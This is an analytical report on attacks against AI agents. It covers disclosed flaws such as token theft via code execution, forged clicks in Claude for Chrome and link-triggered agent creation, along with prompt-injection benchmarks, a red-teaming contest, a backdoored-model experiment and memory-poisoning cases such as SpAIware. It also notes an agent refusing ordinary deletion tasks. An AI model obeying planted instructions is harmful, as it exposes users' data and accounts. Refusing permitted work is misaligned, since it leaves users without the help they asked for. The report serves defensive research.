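Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in May 2025 how a user of an agent could get a cloud service account's token. The group built an investment assistant in which one agent took customers' questions, another gathered news and a third managed share portfolios. The portfolio agent could run Python code to draw charts. An attacker posing as a customer told it to run code that requested the token from the metadata service and returned it in the chat. The token gave the attacker, who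 was only allowed to ask about their own shares, the service account's rights in the cloud. The attack worked because the isolated environment for the code didn't block access to the metadata service.

In another of the nine attacks, the customer asked for someone else's transaction by its number. The database tool returned the transaction because it never checked who owned it. The request contained no deceptive wording, so a filter that looks for suspicious prompts would have little to detect.

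Unit 42 built the assistant in two open-source frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and attacked both versions. The researchers blame the design of the application and its tools rather than either framework. Because they designed the application themselves, the study shows that these design mistakes can be exploited, but not how common they are in real products.

Researchers at XM Cyber found comparable weaknesses in Vertex AI, Google's commercial platform for building and running AI systems. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) describes two ways for someone with a low-level account in a company's Google Cloud project to obtain the token of a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages so its services can work.

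One attack began with permission to update an agent the company had already deployed. The researchers put their own code into a currency conversion tool. When someone next used the tool, the code ran on the agent's machine, where it could request the token. With the token, an attacker could read all chat sessions, the agents' memories and files in the project's storage.

The other method required less access at the start, only Vertex AI's Viewer role, which is supposed to be read-only. If the company used Ray, a system for spreading machine-learning work over many computers, Google's web console showed Viewers a link that opened a command line with full control of the main computer. From there, a Viewer could take a token that allowed reading and writing company data. Attempts to use the token to manage other accounts failed.

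Neither attack depended on prompt injection, and the one through Ray didn't involve a language model at all. The attacker must already have an account in the company's project, perhaps a stolen one, whereas anyone can email a prompt injection. With that account, the attacker doesn't have to persuade a model, so a more resistant model or a better injection filter would not help. Google or its customers could block both attacks completely by changing permissions, but nobody can promise a complete fix for prompt injection. Counting these cases as prompt injections would make the models look worse than they are and direct effort towards the wrong fix.

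The two problems can still combine. If an attacker's text gets an agent to run code, as in Unit 42's investment assistant, the code can reach whatever service account the agent's machine uses. That account's rights then limit the damage.

In March 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* showed how broad an agent's default permissions on Vertex AI could be. The researchers deployed a malicious agent, and its token let them read every storage bucket in the customer's project and access restricted repositories of Google's own software. The token's nominal scope also included services such as Gmail and Google Drive, but it could not access them by default because the account lacked the separate permissions they require.

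### Through software that sends the agent commands

Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, lets Claude read and operate websites where the user is logged in. In April 2026, the browser-security company LayerX found that any other extension could give Claude for Chrome instructions, because it accepted messages from the claude.ai website without checking which program on the page had sent them. LayerX named the flaw ClaudeBleed.

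Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) says this fix "changed what could be asked, but not who could ask it". Manifold Security then found a way to start the tasks without the user (The Hacker News, 2026). A task begins when someone clicks a particular button on claude.ai. Browsers mark every click as coming from a person or from a script, but Anthropic's extension didn't check this mark.

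The rogue extension had permission to run scripts on one website and used it to gain the ability to start a task in the user's mailbox. This gain was smaller than many headlines suggested, because the user still had to approve the task by default. Manifold demonstrated only the trigger, and The Hacker News describes no step that passes the contents of the mail to the rogue extension. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 if the user had turned approvals off.

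The approval step changed in August 2026, with the wider release described in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. A classifier now approves actions that match what the user asked for. If a forged click can still start a task, the classifier would presumably approve Claude's actions because they match the forged request. Anthropic's published tests of these safeguards measure attacks hidden in web content, so they don't show whether a forged click would still work.

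A case published in November 2026 went further. Claude Dispatch let people send tasks from a phone or browser to Claude's desktop program, which can run commands. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* shows that an extension able to control claude.ai could also send tasks, even to a different computer signed in to the same account. Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar package, but the researcher reassured it in follow-up messages, and the extension controlled the page with the approval buttons. The demonstration only opened the calculator, but an employee who used a personal Claude account at work could have exposed the office computer through an extension at home.

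Zenity Labs found that a link alone could make ChatGPT's agent builder create a new agent with the victim's connected accounts. Users create these agents, which OpenAI calls Workspace Agents, by describing what they want, and the agents work with services such as Outlook and Slack. In the attack, the web address contained the description, and the builder carried it out as soon as the page opened. Varonis' earlier Reprompt attack also used a link, but to ask Copilot a question.

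The attacker began with the ability to send someone a link. The victim had to be logged in, have access to Workspace Agents and have already connected at least one service. After one click, the attacker had an agent that acted with the victim's rights, ran every five minutes and took further orders by email. The builder did not check that the user had written the description, and it let that description turn off approvals for sensitive actions. Copilot also had the second flaw.

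### Flaw or intended behaviour

The makers responded very differently to these reports.

| Case | Right at the start | Right at the end | Missing check | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Write text that Copilot reads | Run commands as the developer | Who asked to change the approval setting | Fixed, August 2025 |
| ServiceNow | Create tickets | Read others' tickets or become administrator | Whose request the agents were carrying out | Intended; documentation updated |
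| Vertex AI, agent update | Update an agent | Read chats, memories and stored files | Whether the person updating the agent held the rights its code would have | "Working as intended" |
| Vertex AI, Ray | View resources | Read and write company data | Whether a Viewer should have a command line | "Working as intended" |
| Claude for Chrome | Run scripts on claude.ai | Start tasks in Gmail, Docs and Calendar | Whether a person clicked | Report closed; unpatched on 14 July 2026 |
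| Claude Dispatch | Control claude.ai in a browser | Run commands on a computer | Whether the user sent the work | Accepted as valid; plan to retire the feature |
| ChatGPT agent builder | Send a link | Run an agent with the victim's accounts | Whether the user wrote the description | Fixed in four days |

ServiceNow told Costello that its agents were operating as designed. He agreed in part, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings. He objects to those defaults and, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, wants communication between agents to be off until a company switches it on, but ServiceNow left it on, updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk.

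ServiceNow's argument is reasonable, because customers buy specialised agents to work together, and an agent that fetches records for an administrator needs the administrator's rights. The attack also works only if the agents' tools run without supervision, which AppOmni does not list among the defaults. Costello chose the agents and set up the channel himself, so his test doesn't measure how many customers have an exposed combination. AppOmni, his employer, also had a commercial interest. In the month of the disclosure, it launched a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents (AppOmni, 2025).

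But the design argument covers only the individual steps. ServiceNow's own access rules barred the ordinary user from reading the confidential ticket, yet he ended up reading it. A customer who set those rules had no reason to expect that adding a second agent would undo them. Costello told AdExchanger that only human approval could fix the problem, which would sacrifice much of the automation. In his own article, he suggests a less restrictive measure, putting agents with different duties in separate teams. That would have kept the categorising agent from recruiting the one that could edit records, and it could be the default without ending collaboration altogether.

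Google's position is stronger for the Vertex AI attack that replaces an agent's code than for the Ray attack. Someone allowed to replace the code can already choose what the agent runs, and code on cloud platforms normally runs with the rights of the machine's account. The dispute is about how much that account can do by default, since an agent that converts currencies doesn't need to read everyone's chats. Google's position on the Ray attack is much harder to defend, because a role that customers assign for viewing led to full control of a computer and the power to change data, which customers are unlikely to want.

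Google's later conduct also weakens the claim that nothing needed changing. It had passed XM Cyber's report to its product team to decide whether a fix was required. After Unit 42's study, it rewrote its documentation and advised customers to replace the default account with one of their own that has only the permissions the agent needs. That advice comes close to conceding that the default account's permissions are too broad. Unit 42 says Google has also changed the deployment process since the discovery, but does not say that this was a security fix.

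Researchers can also overstate the severity of a flaw. Manifold also reported that a setting in the address of Claude's side panel could turn off approvals. Anthropic closed the report because only its own extension uses the setting, for tasks the user has already chosen to run unattended. The Hacker News confirmed that the setting exists and that no outsider can currently reach it. Removing the setting would be sensible because a future bug could expose it, but it doesn't help an attacker by itself.

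Anthropic's reason for closing the report on forged clicks is less convincing. It said the ClaudeBleed report already covered the problem and would stay open until there was a complete fix. That internal report was marked as resolved before 9 June, yet Manifold found the relevant code unchanged on 7 July. Weizman raises a similar objection about Dispatch, because other Claude features are still designed to let a web session direct an agent on the user's computer.

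The makers may have responded differently partly because some fixes are harder or more disruptive than others. OpenAI fixed the agent builder within days, and its customers probably lose little if a link can no longer give the builder instructions. ServiceNow also responded quickly to BodySnatcher, another AppOmni finding, which let an attacker who knew a user's email address impersonate them. Restricting agent discovery or Google's service accounts would break things customers already use. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because Manifold says a single line of code would reject forged clicks.

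A behaviour can sensibly be called a security flaw if it breaks a limit that the customer had set or could reasonably rely on. By that test, the ServiceNow and Ray cases are security flaws even if every component followed its specification. Whether the agent-update case is one depends on what the company thought it was granting. The label matters because when a maker calls a behaviour intended, customers can't count on a patch and have to find and change the settings themselves.

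### Why the logs look normal

An access check usually considers an identity *s*, an action *a* and an object *o*, and a typical log entry records the same three things. In the ServiceNow attack, the important entries would be:

(administrator, read, confidential ticket) and (administrator, edit, attacker's ticket).

Both actions are permitted, and the administrator might do either on an ordinary day. The origin of the request made them an attack, but the three values *s*, *a* and *o* don't include it. Two requests with the same values produce identical entries even if one came from the administrator and the other from a stranger's ticket. According to AdExchanger, the agents were operating with the permission of whoever triggered them, not breaking in.

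A stolen service token can also hide who the attacker is. Once a Viewer on Vertex AI uses the service agent's token, his later actions appear under the service agent's identity. An investigator might find an earlier log entry for the command line he opened, but would have to connect it to the later reads. With the ChatGPT agent builder, an agent that the victim appears to have created sends the email from the victim's own account.

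A sequence of entries can reveal more than any one of them. AppOmni recommends comparing the agent's original task with the tools it used. An agent asked to categorise one ticket has no obvious reason to open a second and copy its text into the first. This comparison requires a record of the task and of the messages between agents, which an ordinary access log lacks. It works best for narrow tasks. If the administrator had asked the agents to handle all the day's tickets, reading two and editing one would look routine.

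Companies could also log the integrity labels that Costa and colleagues propose, so that each entry showed whether the agent had read untrusted text before it acted. This would distinguish the entries for the copied ticket from those for the administrator's own requests, but not from those for the agent's legitimate work on tickets, because nearly all of that work also begins with text somebody else wrote.

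## Controlled experiments within a single session

In a controlled experiment, researchers set the conditions in advance, run many attacks on the same agents and count how many succeed. In a single-session experiment, the attacker's text has to take effect during the same task in which it enters the agent's context.

### How a test is built

Each case combines a user task, an injected goal and a check of the outcome. For the office assistant, the task could be to summarise the morning's mail and the injected goal to forward a contract to an outside address. The check could be a short program that searches the assistant's tool calls for a message to that address. Researchers often also run the task without the attack to see whether the agent can do it and whether the check raises false alarms.

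Much of this work follows two benchmarks from 2024, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases with simulated tools, and the planted text always arrives with the result of the agent's first tool call. GPT-4 followed it in 24 percent of cases, as Rashidi notes in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026). In AgentDojo, the agent actually runs its tools. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists AgentDojo as having 629 cases and 74 tools in four scenarios.

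How a study checks for a successful attack affects its results. Rashidi counts a success when a particular string, such as the attacker's address, appears in a call to one of six "action tools". These include web search, so an agent that only looked up a suspicious address would count as hijacked. MCP Security Bench mostly inspects the agent's workspace afterwards, for instance to see whether a phone number in a file has changed. When success depends on what the agent tells the user, researchers often have another language model grade the reply.

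An agent can also do well on such a test by being useless, since an agent that never calls a tool can't send a contract to anyone. In MCP Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues therefore also measure performance under attack (PUA), the share of user tasks the agent completes while someone is attacking it. They combine it with the attack success rate (ASR) into a single score, net resilient performance:

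NRP = PUA × (1 − ASR).

GPT-5 had the best score, 0.84 × (1 − 0.37) = 0.53. It completed 84 percent of its tasks, and 37 percent of attacks against it succeeded. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had a lower attack success rate (20 percent), but it completed only 34 percent of its tasks and scored 0.27.

### Attempts, cases and repeated tries

The same experiment can yield very different success rates depending on what the researchers count. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes the largest recent example, a public contest in which participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, which gives a success rate of 3.2 percent per attempt or 12.8 percent per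 submission. The paper calculates its rate per attempt, so an attack that worked but was never submitted counts as a failure.

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded in 0.5 percent of attempts, but participants found at least one successful attack on it in 13 of 37 scenarios (35 percent).

Contest participants succeeded in fewer scenarios than they would have if every attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success. At that rate, an attacker would have a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 per scenario if they spread them evenly. They would then have been expected to succeed in about 30 of the 37 scenarios, more than twice the actual number.

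Uneven effort may explain part of the difference, but the successes were probably also concentrated in certain scenarios. If so, the 0.5 percent average combines some tasks on which the model was noticeably weaker with many on which persistence achieved nothing. A company would want to know which kind its own agent performs.

### The public contests

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, has run two large contests of this kind. In the first, in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 of the attacks, about 3 percent, succeeded.

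Dziemian and colleagues describe a contest with 464 participants, 13 models, 41 scenarios and $40,000 in prizes. It covered only indirect injection and added a second aim, keeping the user from noticing. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker uses a fake marketing email to try to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The attack succeeds only if the assistant does this and its reply looks normal.

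In most scenarios, a program checked the agent's action and a language model graded its reply. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model. The researchers added concealment because users tend to read an agent's final answer but rarely read its long record of tool calls.

Attacks succeeded in 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0 percent against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3 percent against Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8 percent against Kimi K2 and 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's GPT models were also among the more resistant models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, stresses in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that participants broke every model at least once.

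These rates understate how often the agents did something harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the attacker's action in about 16 percent of attempts, and its reply also met the conditions in about 53 percent of those, for a combined rate of about 8.5 percent. For theft, the 16 percent figure is arguably more relevant, because a user who reads in the reply that the agent has sent a contract to a stranger learns of it too late. Concealment matters more when the user could still undo the damage, as with the hidden deadline.

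Attacks succeeded in 4.8 percent of attempts on agents that called tools such as mail or shopping services, 3.1 percent on agents that operated a screen and 2.5 percent on coding agents. The researchers suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, may have resembled the models' safety training. The order was not the same for every model. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded more often when it operated a screen (1.1 percent) than when it called tools (0.6 percent), and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate for screens was 16.2 percent.

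Unlike an ordinary attacker, participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. An attacker who could adapt to the agent's responses over several turns might do better, but the contest didn't test this.

A few skilled people also strongly influenced the totals. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 8,648 successes therefore represent far fewer separate discoveries. The organisers hid the models' names, and most models faced a similar number of participants (130 to 160), so differences in effort probably don't explain the gap between the best and worst models.

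After the contest, the researchers ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 of these that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. A company that tests its agent only with attacks developed against weak models could therefore get a reassuring result without learning much about how the agent would fare against a determined attacker. CAISI raises a related concern about fixed tests in general, because real attackers keep adapting to their targets.

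### One set of attacks on 34 models

Bazinska and colleagues ran the same set of attacks on every model, unlike a contest, in which each model faces different attacks. They first collected attacks through a game in which 947 people attacked ten invented applications that ran on seven models. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 scored above the game's threshold for success.

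Each application had three levels of defence. The first had only minimal security instructions. The second had more detailed instructions and, where relevant, more harmless data in the context. The third added a check by the same model acting as a judge. For each application and level, the researchers kept the seven attacks that had done best on average across the seven models, 210 in all. They then ran each application's 21 attacks at all three levels, five times each, on 34 models. That gives

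10 × 3 × 21 × 5 = 3,150 outputs per model.

Each output received a score from 0 to 1 for how closely it matched what the attacker wanted, and a model's vulnerability score is the average. This is not quite a success rate, because an average of 0.5 could mean that half the attacks succeeded completely or that all of them half succeeded.

Scores depended heavily on the choice of attacks. The 210 selected attacks averaged 0.56 across the models, while the weaker attacks that the researchers released publicly averaged 0.18. Someone who tested the same models with the public set might conclude that they were fairly safe.

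The three best results came from Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning and Haiku 4.5 without it. Reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, lowered the scores of most models that could run with and without it, but raised those of two very small ones, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Without reasoning, larger models were not significantly more secure than smaller ones from the same family. With reasoning, size helped modestly, mostly between the smallest models and the next size up.

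The other experiments only partly agree about reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues' saved attacks succeeded on Kimi K2 35 percent of the time without reasoning and 30 percent with it, a small improvement in the same direction. In MCP Security Bench, however, reasoning raised the success rate of attacks on Qwen3 8B from 47 to 57 percent, and the share of user tasks the model completed from 51 to 65 percent. Many attacks in that benchmark require the agent to find a file, read it and write something elsewhere, so a model that gets better at using tools also gets better at carrying out the attack. Qwen3 8B is also fairly small, which fits the exception Bazinska and colleagues found.

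The same confusion affects claims about capability. In MCP Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. Bazinska and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be more secure, though the two most capable they tested, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only 8th and 14th for security. Dziemian and colleagues also found that more capable models tended to be more secure, but the correlation was weak (*r* = −0.31) and could easily be due to chance.

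These findings are compatible if capability has two effects. It helps a model recognise that an instruction doesn't come from the user, and it helps the model carry out the instruction if it doesn't recognise this. The difficulty of the attacker's task would then determine which effect is larger. None of the three experiments separates the two effects, but how the developer trained the model seems to matter more than either. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had almost the same score on a test of scientific knowledge, yet attacks succeeded nearly twice as often on Gemini.

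### Success by goal

The largest experiments provide little evidence on whether data theft is easier than privilege escalation or unauthorised writing, though smaller experiments do separate these goals. Dziemian and colleagues mainly divide their results by model, setting and type of wording. Bazinska and colleagues cover six attacker objectives, but compare models by the kind of output the attack affects, such as a message or a tool call.

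Rashidi tested 20 office scenarios, four for each of five goals: stealing calendar data, redirecting email, stealing files, escalating privileges and deleting data. When the attack text came with the first tool result, GPT-4o-mini obeyed it in 12 of 20 cases. The attacks on calendars and email each succeeded in 3 of 4 cases, and those on files, privileges and deletion in 2 of 4. (One table in the paper gives 75 percent for files, but only 2 of 4 fits the total of 12.)

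With so few scenarios, which goal appears easiest depends on how the attacker words the request. In these results it is theft, which succeeded in 8 of 12 attempts, against 2 of 4 for each of the other goals. Rashidi also tried three other wordings. Across all four, deletion had the highest success rate (10 of 16), followed by theft (26 of 48) and escalation (7 of 16).

The labels are also imprecise. The target string is an email address in one escalation scenario and a card number in another. An attack that gets an agent to pass on a card number might count as fraud or theft in another study.

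*SynChain* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared three attacker goals: leaking private data, tampering with privileges and writing without authorisation. The attacker tampered with the model itself rather than using prompt injection, training it on 149 examples before anyone installed it so that it would produce harmful files during ordinary work. The researchers then ran it inside three agent programs, OpenClaw, Codex and Claude Code, with 30 tasks for each goal. The models were small open ones, not OpenAI's or Anthropic's, so "Codex" and "Claude Code" here refer only to the software around the model.

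The table gives the results for attacks that took effect within a single task, with no added defences. The SynChain figures combine the three agent programs.

| Experiment | Theft or leak | Escalation | Unauthorised writing or deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rashidi, first wording | 8 of 12 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Rashidi, all four wordings | 26 of 48 | 7 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Zhang and colleagues (SynChain) | 89 of 90 | 88 of 90 | 89 of 90 |

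Nearly every SynChain attack succeeded, so the results can't reveal any difference in difficulty between goals. They are also a poor guide to attacks by an outsider who sends an email, because they measure how reliably a sabotaged model does what its saboteur trained it to do. Prompt injection depends instead on whether a model that hasn't been sabotaged mistakes an outsider's text for an instruction.

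MCP Security Bench covers six attacker goals: gaining remote control, obtaining personal data, changing sensitive data, stopping a running program, stealing information from the agent's context and leaking the name of its model. Zhang and colleagues ran 2,000 cases on each of ten models, and 40 percent of the attacks succeeded on average. They report the results by technique rather than by goal, and most techniques serve five of the goals at once. Only leaking the model's name has its own techniques. When a malicious tool included a field for the name, the agents supplied it 76.5 percent of the time, the highest average for any technique.

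The result suggests that an attacker can get information more easily through a request that looks like part of the agent's task than through an instruction that interrupts it. It doesn't show that agents readily give away secrets. A model's name is harmless in most settings, and a tool might have a legitimate reason to ask for it. The agent also only had to complete a form, which didn't require it to disobey the user or take an extra step.

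Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLeak*, tested this idea with more sensitive information. The attacker publishes a tool that the user installs, and the tool's name and description lead the agent to choose it and hand over information as input. In the main tests, agents chose the malicious tool in 92 percent of cases when the target was the user's prompt, 89 percent when it was the conversation history and 86 percent when it was the list of installed tools. The agents passed on the prompt almost word for word, but on average only about 65 percent of the tool names.

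The rates were lower on a commercial product, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent chose the malicious tool, one of 20 available, in 22 of 100 cases. When it did, it handed over nearly all the information the attacker wanted. Jia and colleagues had developed the attack on a small open model without trying it on Sonnet 4.6, so an attacker who practised on the commercial product might do better. ContextLeak covers only data theft, so it doesn't show whether other goals would have been harder to achieve.

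These experiments also end at different stages of data theft. In one of MCP Security Bench's tasks, the agent steals a phone number by copying it into another local file. No data leaves the computer, so an agent with no internet access could fail this test completely and still be safe from theft. ContextLeak measures what the agent passes to the malicious tool and relies on earlier work to show that the tool could send it on. Rashidi requires the agent to call a tool such as email and include the attacker's address in the call.

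The available experiments therefore give no good reason to think that one of the three goals succeeds more often than the others, but they can't rule out a large difference either. A fair comparison would change only the goal and keep the same model, user task, place where the text arrives and style of wording. It would also need about 385 independent trials for each goal to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50 and 60 percent, whereas Rashidi had four per goal for each wording.

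Attacker goals differ in how much work they require, which complicates even a well-designed comparison. Forwarding an email takes one tool call, while changing access rights might require the agent to find an account, look up a role and then edit it. If privilege escalation failed more often than exfiltration, the reason could be the number of steps rather than greater caution about permissions. Researchers could separate these explanations by measuring how often the agent completes the same steps when a user legitimately requests them.

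### Whether the agent sees the attack

Rashidi placed hostile text in the result of one of the first five tool calls and varied which one. The attack success rate against GPT-4o-mini fell from 60 percent at the first call to 20 percent at the second, 10 percent at the third and zero at the fourth and fifth. This decline doesn't necessarily mean that the model became more careful as it worked, because an attack can fail without the model resisting it.

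The records of the runs suggest a simpler explanation for most of the fall. At the second position, the agent finished 13 of the 20 tasks before it reached the tool with the hostile text. The success rate is a product of two shares, the runs in which the agent read the text and the runs in which it then obeyed:

- First position: 18/20 × 12/18 = 12/20.
- Second position: 7/20 × 4/7 = 4/20.
- Third position: 7/20 × 2/7 = 2/20.

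Among the agents that read the text, the share that obeyed fell only from 67 to 57 percent between the first and second positions. It fell further at the third, but with only seven runs, that drop could be chance. None of the tasks needed more than three tools, so an attack at the fourth or fifth position was unlikely to reach the agent. Rashidi proposes cleaning the first tool result because 67 percent of the successes came from there, but that share is largely due to the short tasks. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls would read many more results after the first.

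The same distinction matters for the result for Claude Haiku 4.5, which obeyed none of the attacks at any position. With the attack text at the first position, it called no tools in 9 of 20 cases and so never saw the text. It called at least one tool in the other 11. Even if it saw the text in all 11, its true rate of obeying could be as high as 24 percent at 95 percent confidence.

The split also differs by goal. In the four escalation cases, Haiku called tools every time and took no harmful action. In the four deletion cases, it never called a tool and instead refused the task, said it lacked permission or suggested that the user do the work by hand. The zero score for deletion therefore reflects Haiku's reluctance to do the user's own task.

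### What the benchmarks leave untested

A benchmark can have thousands of cases and still test only a few kinds of attack. Chang and colleagues found such gaps when they used their nine dimensions to describe the cases in nine benchmarks.

The dimensions form 36 pairs with four combinations of categories each, or 144 combinations in all. Even together, the nine benchmarks have no case for 13 percent of these, or about 19. Most of the missing combinations involve categories that are uncommon in the benchmarks.

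Covering every pair is a modest standard, since a single case covers 36 of the 144 pairwise combinations and six well-chosen cases could cover them all. The benchmarks therefore have gaps because they repeatedly test similar attacks, not because they have too few cases. Covering every pair would still leave most of the 512 full combinations of the nine dimensions untested.

To test whether the gaps matter, Chang and colleagues took 40 cases from AgentDojo's Workspace set and generated variants with different properties. Some variants succeeded where the original attacks had failed, and some changed how well the agent completed the user's task. A low success rate on the original cases would therefore have partly reflected which cases were used. Forty cases from one part of one benchmark can't show how large this effect is in general, but they suggest that a claim of resistance to "prompt injection"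 as a whole is too broad.

### Why the rates don't form one ranking

Ranking all the models in a single table by their published success rates would be misleading, as the results for GPT-4o-mini show. Its rate was 60 percent in Rashidi's first test and 59 percent in MCP Security Bench, but these figures measure different things. The first comes from 12 successes in 20 cases with one kind of attack. The second is an average over 12 kinds of attack, with rates from 3 to 95 percent, and a different mixture of attacks would have produced a different average.

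GPT-5's results in MCP Security Bench vary even more. Attacks that disguised a tool's response as a message from the user succeeded in 0.3 percent of cases, while attacks that put instructions in a tool's description succeeded in 49 percent. When a tool requested the model's name, GPT-5 gave it in 99 percent of cases. The overall attack success rate of 37 percent describes none of these results well. The 0.3 and 49 percent figures may both be irrelevant to a company that writes all its own tools, since outsiders can't write its tool descriptions or control its tools' responses.

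Even the ranking of models can change between tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best result in Bazinska and colleagues' tests, ahead of Sonnet 4.5, but it was the weakest of the three Claude models in the 2026 contest. The contest organisers turned reasoning on for Haiku and off for Sonnet and Opus, which should have helped Haiku if reasoning improves security. The two tests also used different attacks, and only Bazinska and colleagues included attacks typed directly by the user.

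The way attacks are selected also affects the success rate. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.5 percent of the time in the contest and 45 percent of the time when the researchers ran the saved attacks. The second rate is higher because every saved attack had already beaten at least one model, while the contest rate included all the failed attempts. Gemini was the weakest model in the contest, but Qwen3 VL (53 percent) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51 percent) were weaker against the saved attacks.

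Comparisons between models within one test are safer, though they can also be unfair. Of the saved attacks, 16 percent succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, compared with 45 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had developed some of these attacks against the older model and none against the newer one. But the researchers had saved at most nine attacks per model and scenario, so at most 14 percent of the set came from attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is too few to explain the whole gap. The newer model was probably more resistant.

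None of these experiments covers the current flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The old percentages should not be applied to them, given the improvement from one Gemini version to the next. But people who attacked a newer model directly would probably still find wordings that work on it, as the contest participants did with every model they were given.

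## Persistent state corruption: disclosed cases and experiments across sessions

Some attacks change the state an agent keeps between sessions and cause harm in later ones, so single-session experiments can't measure them. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Claude since 2024, and three experiments from 2026 measured how often they work.

### What an agent keeps

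Chang and colleagues count memories, preferences, configuration and skills (installable instructions for a specific type of task) as state an agent retains. Instruction files and indexed documents can also carry an attacker's text into later sessions. The table shows who can usually change each of these and when it takes effect again, though products differ.

| Retained state | Who can write to it | When it returns |
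|---|---|---|
| Memory entries | The agent, or a separate model that follows the conversation; the user | In every session, or when an entry seems relevant to a request |
| Preferences | The user; often the agent | With the other memories, or when the agent reads the file that holds them |
| Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md | The user, the agent and anyone else who can change the project's files | At the start of each session in the project |
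| Skills | The author, anyone who alters a copy before installation, and the user | Each time the user or agent invokes the skill |
| Settings | The user, programs running with the user's rights and sometimes the agent | When the software starts or a particular event occurs |
| Indexed documents | Anyone who can add to or edit the collection | When a passage resembles the current request |

Some of these are more reliable routes for an attacker than others. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, note that Claude Code and Codex automatically load their main instruction files, CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. Other files, such as notes on a user's favourite software libraries, enter the context only if the agent decides to read them. People also copy instruction files from public repositories, so an outsider may get a rule into one without prompt injection.

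Settings can affect an agent even if the model never reads them. Gadgil and colleagues describe a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious software package changed Claude Code's global memory files and one of its hooks (commands that the program runs at set moments). The changes affected every project and survived a reboot. The package edited the files itself, so a more cautious model would not have prevented the changes. Anthropic has since blocked that method.

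### Write, dormancy and return

A typical attack, like the earlier one with the false archive address, has three stages. Outside text causes the agent to write an entry to its persistent state, the entry goes unused while the user does other work, and a new request brings it back into the agent's context.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe this with two equations. Let *M* be the stored memories, *U* a user's request together with any attached document, and *W* the process that writes new memories. After the request, the store is

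*M*′ = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*).

In a later session with a new request *U*′, a retrieval process *R* selects memories and the model *G* produces the response

*y* = *G*(*U*′, *R*(*U*′, *M*′)).

The hostile document is part of *U* but not of *U*′, so it can affect the later response only through *M*′. Deleting the document does not change *M*′, so to undo the attack, the user has to find and delete the saved entry and anything the agent has since produced from it.

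A flaw called CoSnitch in the consumer version of Copilot let a web page write to the memory Copilot keeps about a user when the user asked for a summary. According to the United Nations University, the planted entries remained after the user changed passwords, signed out or switched to another device.

The attacker's text also gains authority when it is retrieved from memory. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojan Hippo Bench* that the software puts retrieved memories in the system prompt, next to the developer's instructions, rather than among the tool results. Models give extra weight to the system prompt, which protects the user while the attacker's text is in an email but helps the attacker once it is in memory. Filters that inspect only tool results will also miss the retrieved text.

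### Disclosed cases

Security researcher Johann Rehberger describes SpAIware, a 2024 attack on ChatGPT that he discovered, in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The attack combined ChatGPT's memory feature, which was new at the time, with an existing way of leaking data. When a user of the ChatGPT Mac app opened a malicious website or document, the content made ChatGPT save an instruction in its memory. In every later conversation, ChatGPT leaked the user's messages and its own replies by putting them in the URL of an invisible image. Copilot later leaked data in a similar way in EchoLeak.

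OpenAI had introduced a check on such addresses in December 2023, but it ran in the app on the user's device, and the Mac app shipped without it. In May 2024, Rehberger reported that outside text could make ChatGPT write to its memory. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. He sent a demonstration of the complete attack in June, and OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September. The fix blocked the leak through images, but a website could still make ChatGPT save a memory. ZombieAgent later combined a planted memory with a different way of sending data out.

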